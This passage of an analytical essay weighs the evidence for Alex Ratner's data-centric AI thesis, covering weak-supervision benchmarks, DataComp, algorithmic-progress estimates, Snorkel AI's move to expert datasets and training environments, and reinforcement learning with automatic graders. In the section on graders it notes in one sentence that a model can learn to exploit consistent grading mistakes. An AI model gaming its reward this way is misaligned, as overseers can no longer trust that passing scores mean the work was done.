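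They used eight English datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark Ratner co-wrote. The tasks included sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, finding names, and identifying relations between chemicals and proteins. They compared five ways of training on weak labels, all starting from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

None of the weak supervision methods did noticeably better than the weak labels themselves unless they had clean validation examples. But ordinary fine-tuning on those same examples worked better once there were enough of them. On most of the classification tasks, fine-tuning overtook COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, at around 10 clean examples per class, or 20 labels for film reviews, which have two classes. For finding names, it needed 50 labeled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other to overtake COSINE.

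A team could also use both kinds of label, training on the weak ones first and then the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues found that a simple version of this approach matched the sophisticated methods. But once they had 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, the weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Pretraining explains much of this. RoBERTa had been pretrained on about 100 billion words, so when it was then trained only on noisy labels, it initially predicted the correct labels better than the noisy ones. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a version pretrained on a million words, which had trouble outperforming the weak labels throughout training. Pretraining on the larger corpus had already supplied much of the knowledge that Stanford's 2017 experiments had needed large training sets to provide.

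This seriously weakens the bottleneck claim on simple tasks, since collecting 20 labels doesn't take months. It doesn't weaken the lever claim, because every method started from the same model. If anything, it favors Ng's advice to label a few examples carefully over Ratner's preference for many noisy labels. But Zhu and colleagues were criticizing training methods in the research literature, not Snorkel AI's product. They also acknowledged that most of their weak labels came from simple rules, and that they hadn't tested labels from large language models, which Ratner was by then promoting.

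Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), two of whom had previously published with Ratner, replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the benchmark was too easy. They confirmed the earlier result on six existing datasets, finding that hand labeling caught up with weak supervision at fewer than 200 clean labels on four of them. They then assembled five harder tasks, with more classes, rarer classes or a need for expertise.

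On two of these, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, hand labeling had not caught up at 1,000 labels. On a third, a law student wrote rules to find unfair clauses in terms of service. The model with rules scored 58.2 F1 and the one without scored 34.7, even when both used all 200 available clean labels. (The paper's text gives a much smaller gap of 5%.)

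The clearest results are for the chemical and protein task, which Zhu and colleagues had also used. Zhang and colleagues improved its rules with help from a neuroscience doctoral student. Hand labeling then needed about 1,600 labels to match the rules on F1, up from about 800. The table shows accuracy with the improved rules. The model with rules also trains on the clean labels.

| Clean labels | Per class | Clean labels only (% correct) | Rules plus clean labels (% correct) |
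|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 20 | 58.5 | 68.5 |
| 401 | 40 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| 803 | 80 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| 1,607 | 161 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

The rules added 12 points at 100 labels but only half a point at 803, so a catch-up point of 1,600 labels makes weak supervision look more valuable than it was for most of that range. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. The bank-query task has so many classes that 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the 10 or so that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on simpler tasks.

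Neither group timed anyone. At ten seconds a label, the rate Stanford assumed in 2017, a person could produce 1,000 labels in under three hours. If a lawyer has to spend five minutes on a document for each label, 1,000 labels take 83 hours. Writing rules also took work. The bank task used 209 rules, and the team consulted 250 labeled examples while writing rules for the Amazon task, which the catch-up figures don't include. A better argument for rules is that they can be reused. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English and applied their existing English rules, and hand labeling again needed more than 1,000 labels to catch up.

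The bottleneck claim therefore still holds for specialized tasks with many or rare categories, but in a weaker form. The results were less favorable to Snorkel's label model, Ratner's statistical method for combining rules. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a plain majority vote instead, and in their comparison it performed as well as the label model or slightly better.

### Changing only the data

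Better evidence for the lever claim came from a project about selecting data instead of labeling it. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), including Ratner, reversed the usual benchmark as Ng's competition had, but on a far larger scale. They collected 12.8 billion captioned images from the web and fixed the model, training code and amount of computation, so participants could change only the training set. The model was CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by choosing the best-fitting category name.

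The best of the team's own filters kept an image if it resembled the photographs in ImageNet and if its match with its caption scored in the top 30% under an existing CLIP model. About 1.4 billion image-caption pairs met both conditions. Training on them instead of the whole pool raised accuracy on ImageNet from 72.3% to 79.2%.

| Training data | Model | Relative computation | ImageNet accuracy |
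|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, a public dataset | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private dataset | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 75.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 (larger) | 5.9 | 78.0% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-g/14 (larger still) | 9 | 78.5% |
| DataComp's filtered set | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 79.2% |

*DataComp* provides much cleaner evidence than the 2021 examples. At the steel plant, the modelers had to use contradictory labels, and Ratner's chest X-ray figures didn't separate the effect of label quality from that of label quantity. In *DataComp*, the first, second and last rows of the table differ only in the data, and other researchers can rerun the experiment. The model trained on the filtered set also beat a larger model that used nine times as much computation.

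The ImageNet score overstates the benefit of a filter that selects images like those in ImageNet. Filtering raised the average score across all 38 tests from 62.1 to 66.3, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 on ImageNet. The filter also depended on an earlier CLIP model, so here too a good model helped make the good data.

Gadre and colleagues couldn't compare data with architecture because their rules forbade changing the architecture. The larger models in the table are bigger versions of the same design, the vision transformer. A fair comparison would give a second team the same budget to design a better architecture. The result also provides no evidence about labeling, since the captions came with the images. It strongly supports the lever claim for a team that is pretraining a model and can choose its training data.

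### The case for architecture and computation

The main rival to the progress claim is the view that computation drives the field. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton wasn't writing about Ratner, but a labeling function also builds in human knowledge, through the data. Foundation models have succeeded on tasks that once needed hand-written rules, which is the sort of outcome he predicted.

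Research on scaling treated data as essential but tied the amount a developer needs to the computation available. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra computation to train a larger model. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, known by the name of the model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained, found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. A developer with 100 times the computation should therefore train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

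In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much individual changes contributed to that progress. They measured how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. Most of the changes they tested, such as new activation functions and learning schedules, each saved less than half the computation. The exception was the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

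Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance of size and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. The transformer's share is then log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%.

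These figures are evidence that architecture matters, but not that it matters more than data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left data quality out of the total, so its share is zero regardless of its actual effect. They noted that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though a 2024 successor to *DataComp* for text claimed a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also objected to the long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest and the LSTM runs stopped even lower. It concluded that data quality and scale-dependent inventions both matter.

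Millidge argued that training data explains why Qwen3, a 2025 model, performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same architecture. He conceded that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new model designs each on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

In a small test of the argument, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models using the combinations. Better data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

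That is the most direct support for the progress claim, but the split between data and models is less clear than it looks. Multiplying their separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, while Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years, so the two gains evidently overlap. If both are measured from the 2019 starting point, crediting data with the full 12.0 first leaves a factor of only 1.25 for models. Crediting models with the full 3.7 first leaves a factor of about 4 for data, which makes the two contributions nearly equal.

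Patel and Han also warned that their models were tiny by current standards and that careful filtering may matter less for large ones. They thought model research was probably most valuable for making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

The two studies cover different periods, which makes their headline numbers easier to reconcile. Gundlach and colleagues started in 2012 and counted the invention of the transformer. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Together, the results suggest that one architectural change reshaped the field and that data then drove much of the improvement that followed. That fits Ré's idea of a pendulum better than it fits a general law that data matters more.

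Neither study explains why progress has sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either better data or better models would produce such a fall, so the trend alone can't settle the argument.

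### The lab that kept inventing architectures

Ré's lab kept working on models. At the end of October 2021, months after Ré wrote that new models had run into diminishing returns, the lab published S4, an architecture for long sequences. S4 is a state space model, which carries forward a running summary of the sequence instead of comparing each token with the others, as a transformer does. Ratner was not an author of the S4 paper.

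S4 is consistent with the lever claim, because a hospital that can download a strong model can sensibly work on its data while a university lab looks for the next architecture. Ré and Arora used state space models to argue that models were becoming commodities. They reasoned that if a design based on decades-old signal processing could also learn from examples in a prompt, then that ability didn't depend on one company's secret methods.

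The progress claim is harder to reconcile with S4. Researchers who were sure that architecture had little left to offer would have had little reason to design a new one. But academics choose projects for many reasons, so a lab's choice is much weaker evidence than the experiments on either side.

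## From labels to expert tasks and training environments, 2025 to 2026

When Snorkel AI announced an $85 million funding round in 2021, it promised that customers could adapt their models without months of hand labeling. By 2025, pretrained models had made simple labels cheap, and the company was changing its business. By 2026, its growth came mainly from selling finished data that experts had spent hours making.

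### From software to finished datasets

Ratner announced Expert Data-as-a-Service on May 29, 2025, in Snorkel AI's *Building the data development platform for specialized AI* (2025). The service supplies custom datasets, built by experts in thousands of fields, for testing and further training AI models. Ratner argued that the first chatbots had learned from the public internet and general-purpose annotators, but that agents, which use tools and act over many steps, would need "expert-level data". He also repeated his commodity argument, predicting that proprietary expert data would become the center of AI development as models standardized.

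Snorkel AI now sells scoring guides and training environments as well as datasets, according to Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026). A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a developer's workstation, where an agent can attempt tasks. Tens of thousands of experts help write the tasks. The company still offers its labeling software, Snorkel Flow, according to Feyzkhanov's *From Agent Traces to Agent Simulations*, but it now calls itself "the frontier AI data lab" (Snorkel AI, 2026).

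The company's customers have also changed. In 2022 Ratner stressed the needs of banks and hospitals. By April 2026 he said the company worked with nearly all the major frontier labs, which develop the general models he had once called commodities.

### What Ratner now claims

Ratner restated his argument that month in a podcast interview, Bronsdon's *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap* (2026). His example was a team that wants its coding agent to get better at COBOL, an old programming language, in hospital systems. The team gets data to measure where the agent falls short, he said, and then data or environments to improve it. It doesn't "perform brain surgery on the neurons" or invent a successor to the transformer. He guessed that 95% of teams work this way, adding that he didn't know the right figure.

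This is the lever claim, and the COBOL example makes it look easier to defend than it is. Ratner compared data with inventing an architecture, which is about the most expensive alternative. He did not compare it with better instructions, a searchable copy of the system's documentation, or a larger model, which a hospital's engineers would be more likely to try.

He also claimed that leaps in data had moved the field more than leaps in algorithms, and recalled that work on ImageNet and other datasets had begun to persuade people of this. ImageNet doesn't clearly support the claim, because its best-known success, AlexNet in 2012, also used a deep network and graphics processors.

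Some of Ratner's older argument has gone. He didn't mention labeling functions or the label model in the interview, and he said the simple labels crowds once supplied, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, are "not valuable anymore". He still thinks experts belong at the center of the work, but their work has changed. In 2019 a doctor wrote a six-line rule that a computer applied to thousands of reports, whereas a lawyer in 2026 may spend 10 to 15 hours on one task.

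Tests of difficult professional work are now scarce, as labels for film reviews once were, which gives the bottleneck claim new support. At 10 hours each, 1,000 tasks would take one lawyer 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

### The five parts of a training task

Ratner explained the new product to Bronsdon by comparing it with school exams. A year or two earlier, he said, the data for teaching or testing a model was like a multiple-choice exam and needed only questions and an answer key. Today's tasks are more like asking a student to look up references on the library computer and write a report. Such a task has five parts, including an optional reference answer. The table compares them with the parts of an ordinary labeled example.

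| Part | Library report | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a report on a given theme, with at least five citations | Decide whether an email is spam |
| Environment | The desk, pencil and library computer | None |
| Reference answer | An example of a good report | The label "spam" |
| Scoring guide, or rubric | Criteria that a good report must meet | The answer must match the label |
| Grader, or verifier | A person or program that applies the criteria | A program that compares the two |

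Graders need the scoring guide because two very different reports can both be good, so they can't match a report against a single correct answer. Deutscher says these guides can run to several pages. For a programming task, the guide has to cover security and speed as well as whether the code works.

Ratner criticized startups that sell only environments, such as a copy of a customer-management program, under the slogan that data is dead. He argued that a good developer designs the task and the environment to suit each other, so separating them makes both less useful. This is a sensible point about design, but it also favors a company that sells both.

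Labeling is still part of this process, as quality control. Ratner estimated that 40 to 50% of the time spent making a task or environment goes into review, which he called "basically labeling". If so, automating everything except review would make production at most 2 to 2.5 times faster (1/0.5 to 1/0.4). To go faster than that, the company has to speed up review too. Its experts design the scenarios and scoring criteria while AI models do much of the quality checking, according to *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

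Snorkel also appears to have moved toward Andrew Ng's way of handling disagreement. Deutscher writes that when two reviewers score the same response differently, it is usually because the criteria are inconsistent, and that Snorkel uses such feedback to improve the criteria. Ng recommended nearly the same thing in 2021, when Snorkel's signature method was to weigh conflicting votes statistically.

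Ratner also argues in 2026 that people's ability to build agents has outpaced their ability to measure them. He says measurement lags most where an agent must take in a messy environment, work through many steps, or produce something long and complex. A programmer at a company, for example, has to deal with a huge codebase, messages from colleagues and changing requirements, whereas a competition problem is a paragraph with one right answer. To help close this gap, Ratner's company put $3 million into grants for public benchmarks, a commitment that had grown to $30 million by November 2026, according to *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026).

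Harder benchmarks can keep up with improving agents for a while. In August 2026 Snorkel AI reported that leading agents had reached 84% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work, while the best model scored 43.5% on its harder successor. Ng also emphasized measurement in an October 2025 letter, writing that the best predictor of how quickly a team improves an agent is how disciplined it is about measuring performance and finding the causes of errors. That fits his data-centric advice of 2021, but it doesn't imply that teams must buy expert datasets, since a team that traces an error to a badly worded instruction can just rewrite the instruction.

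### What would still count against the thesis?

Once "data" includes environments, scoring guides and graders, the term may cover nearly everything except architecture. Building a simulated workstation, for instance, would count as data work even though it is software engineering. And if measuring a model counts as data work, a researcher who tests a new architecture on a benchmark is also doing data-centric AI.

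The wider definition isn't arbitrary, which gives Ratner a partial defense. Labels and scoring guides both record an expert's judgment, either of the right answer or of what a good answer looks like. Labeling functions were already programs for judging examples, so graders are fairly similar to them. Ratner called the boundary "kind of semantics" when he was asked about it.

The boundary of what counts as data still matters, because a thesis that counts every improvement as data can't be wrong. The lever claim remains testable if the package excludes the architecture, the training procedure, and the amount of computation. One group could spend a month writing new tasks for a fixed model and training procedure. A second group, with the same budget, could keep the tasks fixed and improve the procedure or train for longer. If the second group usually gained more, the lever claim would be false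 for that kind of work.

Testing the progress claim requires a longer comparison, like the one Patel and Han ran on pretraining data. Researchers would train old and new models on old and new packages and see which change mattered more. Ordinary product comparisons can't settle this. Sobel, for example, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 71% of 26 coding tasks on a single try, up from 53% for Fable 5.1, as failures in the middle of terminal sessions nearly disappeared. This is useful for identifying what improved, but not whether Anthropic changed the data, the training procedure or something else.

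### Experts or programs?

Ratner's second principle in 2021 was that data work must be programmatic. Snorkel now relies on tens of thousands of experts and seems to have retreated from that principle. In mid-2025, AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?* still contrasted Snorkel's automation with its rival Labelbox, which promoted its network of over 10,000 expert labelers. Snorkel has since assembled a larger network than that.

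Ratner replies that neither people nor automation can produce useful tasks alone. He told Bronsdon that even excellent experts often guess wrong about where a model will fail, so hiring more of them isn't enough. Fully automatic generation also falls short, because it adds no knowledge that the model lacks. His company keeps experts at the center of the process and uses AI to speed up each step around them.

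This is plausible, but weaker than the principle he started with. The old version had a precise mechanism, a mathematical guarantee and published comparisons with hand labeling. For the new version, Ratner has given a general description and an estimate of how the time divides. A convincing test would compare how many hours experts need, with and without the company's tools, to produce a task that passes review.

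The economics have also changed. Developers could reuse labeling functions on more documents at little extra cost, while a second legal research task needs much of the same work as the first. Automation can make that work cheaper, but the savings no longer grow just because there is more raw data.

### Can models learn without experts?

Reinforcement learning poses a more serious challenge. A model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This requires a way to recognize a good answer, but nobody has to supply one for the model to imitate. A computer can often recognize a good answer by checking the final number in a math problem or running tests on a program.

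Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and two pass the tests. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A common training method subtracts that average from each score, leaving +0.75 for the successes and −0.25 for the failures, and then rescales the results. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This helps explain why Ratner's customers want tasks that expose weaknesses, but also means a task can be too hard to be useful.

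In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers rewarded a pretrained language model for correct answers and for using the required format, without first training it on worked solutions. Its single-try accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People didn't need to write out the reasoning they wanted the model to learn, but they still supplied problems with checkable answers, and the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started training its successor, R1, with a small set of curated examples.

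*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems as well. A single model invented programming puzzles and solved them. For example, it might write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gave the correct answer. The model received one reward for solving puzzles and another for inventing puzzles of the right difficulty. If it solved a puzzle in two of eight attempts, the reward for inventing it was 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it never solved the puzzle, that reward was zero. The resulting models did better overall on coding and math tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples.

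Ratner is generally skeptical of such schemes. He told Bronsdon that a student who knows nothing about ancient Sumerian theology can't learn the subject by writing his own curriculum and test. Likewise, a language model won't fill its blind spots by generating its own data. He allowed exceptions, such as using a large model to train a smaller one, and said the old technique of self-supervision "can help a little bit".

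This reply is weak where a computer can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, the model that invents the puzzles doesn't have to predict what its program will output, because running the program reveals it. This gives the model information it lacked and a nearly endless supply of new puzzles to practice on. People still have to decide which skills matter and build the checks, which can be incomplete. Code may pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. But training data can now have value without a human expert adding something to it.

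The reply is much stronger where there is no automatic check. No program can calculate what the Sumerians believed about the afterlife, or whether a 30-page legal memo gives good advice. A model can grade its own work, but it may then reward its own misconceptions. In *R-Zero* (Chengsong Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, one copy of a model wrote math questions and another learned from them, using its own most common answer as the answer key. The models improved on outside tests, but the answer key became less accurate as the questions got harder.

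Better graders would help. Snorkel AI reported that Rox, a startup that makes sales agents, raised the accuracy of its automatic grading from 75% with a simple AI judge to more than 99% with a specialized one. If a judge is right 75% of the time on good and bad answers alike, it passes 75% of good answers and 25% of bad ones. The model learns from the gap between those rates, which is 50 points instead of the 100 a perfect judge would give. Random mistakes like these mostly slow learning down, but consistent ones are worse because the model can learn to exploit them.

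In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different solution to the shortage of checks. Silver led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They expected agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, could take its reward from a user's heart rate and sleep. They warned that if people judge an agent's ideas in advance, the agent can't discover strategies better than those the judges recognize, which is an argument against relying on even good expert scoring guides.

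Their proposal suits some tasks better than others. A heart rate is available within minutes, but the quality of a contract may become clear only in a lawsuit ten years later. Someone also has to decide which measurements to reward. Ratner's own example of the library computer suggests a middle position. An agent with access to the library could learn about Sumerian theology from books instead of from an expert, though it might still need an expert to judge the report.

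How much this objection damages the thesis depends on what "data" means. If it means expert-written answers, learning from experience is a rival to it. If it includes environments and graders, Silver and Sutton's program would need a great deal of data, and Ratner could count its success as support for his thesis. The defensible version of the thesis is narrower than either of these and holds that expert judgment remains valuable where mistakes have serious consequences and nothing cheaper can detect them.

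### The seller's interest

Ratner's company sells what he says the field needs most, which is a reason to check his evidence carefully but doesn't make him wrong. He was making the argument at Stanford before the company existed, and the experiments from that period include several results unfavorable to his method.

Customers evidently find the product worth buying. In a September 2026 post quoted by Deutscher, Ratner wrote that the company had "grown over 18 times" since launching the data service and had reached an annualized revenue run rate of $375 million. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so actual annual revenue may differ. The growth started from a small base, about $20 million a year earlier according to 中财网. In April, Ratner himself had mocked environment startups for selling one product to ten labs and annualizing the sales.

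Even with those qualifications, the demand is some evidence that the data helps. Frontier labs employ people who can test whether a dataset improves a model, and they probably wouldn't keep spending on this scale if it never did. Their purchases show that the data is worth its price, but not that it improves models more than other inputs do. The same labs spend far more on computing power, so if spending measured importance, computing power would rank well above data.

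The company's published results don't fill this gap. The Rox figures and a similar result from a telecommunications company, whose graders improved from 55% to 88% accuracy, compare specialized graders with basic ones. They don't measure how much a model improved after training on Snorkel's data, or how it would have done with a competitor's data or with the same money spent on computation.

Ratner's commodity argument is also in tension with his new business. If nearly all the major labs buy expert data from the same few suppliers, that data can't give any of them much more advantage than a model everyone can download. Ratner would presumably answer that the datasets are custom-made and private. That may protect each customer's advantage, but it also keeps outside researchers from testing how much the data contributes.
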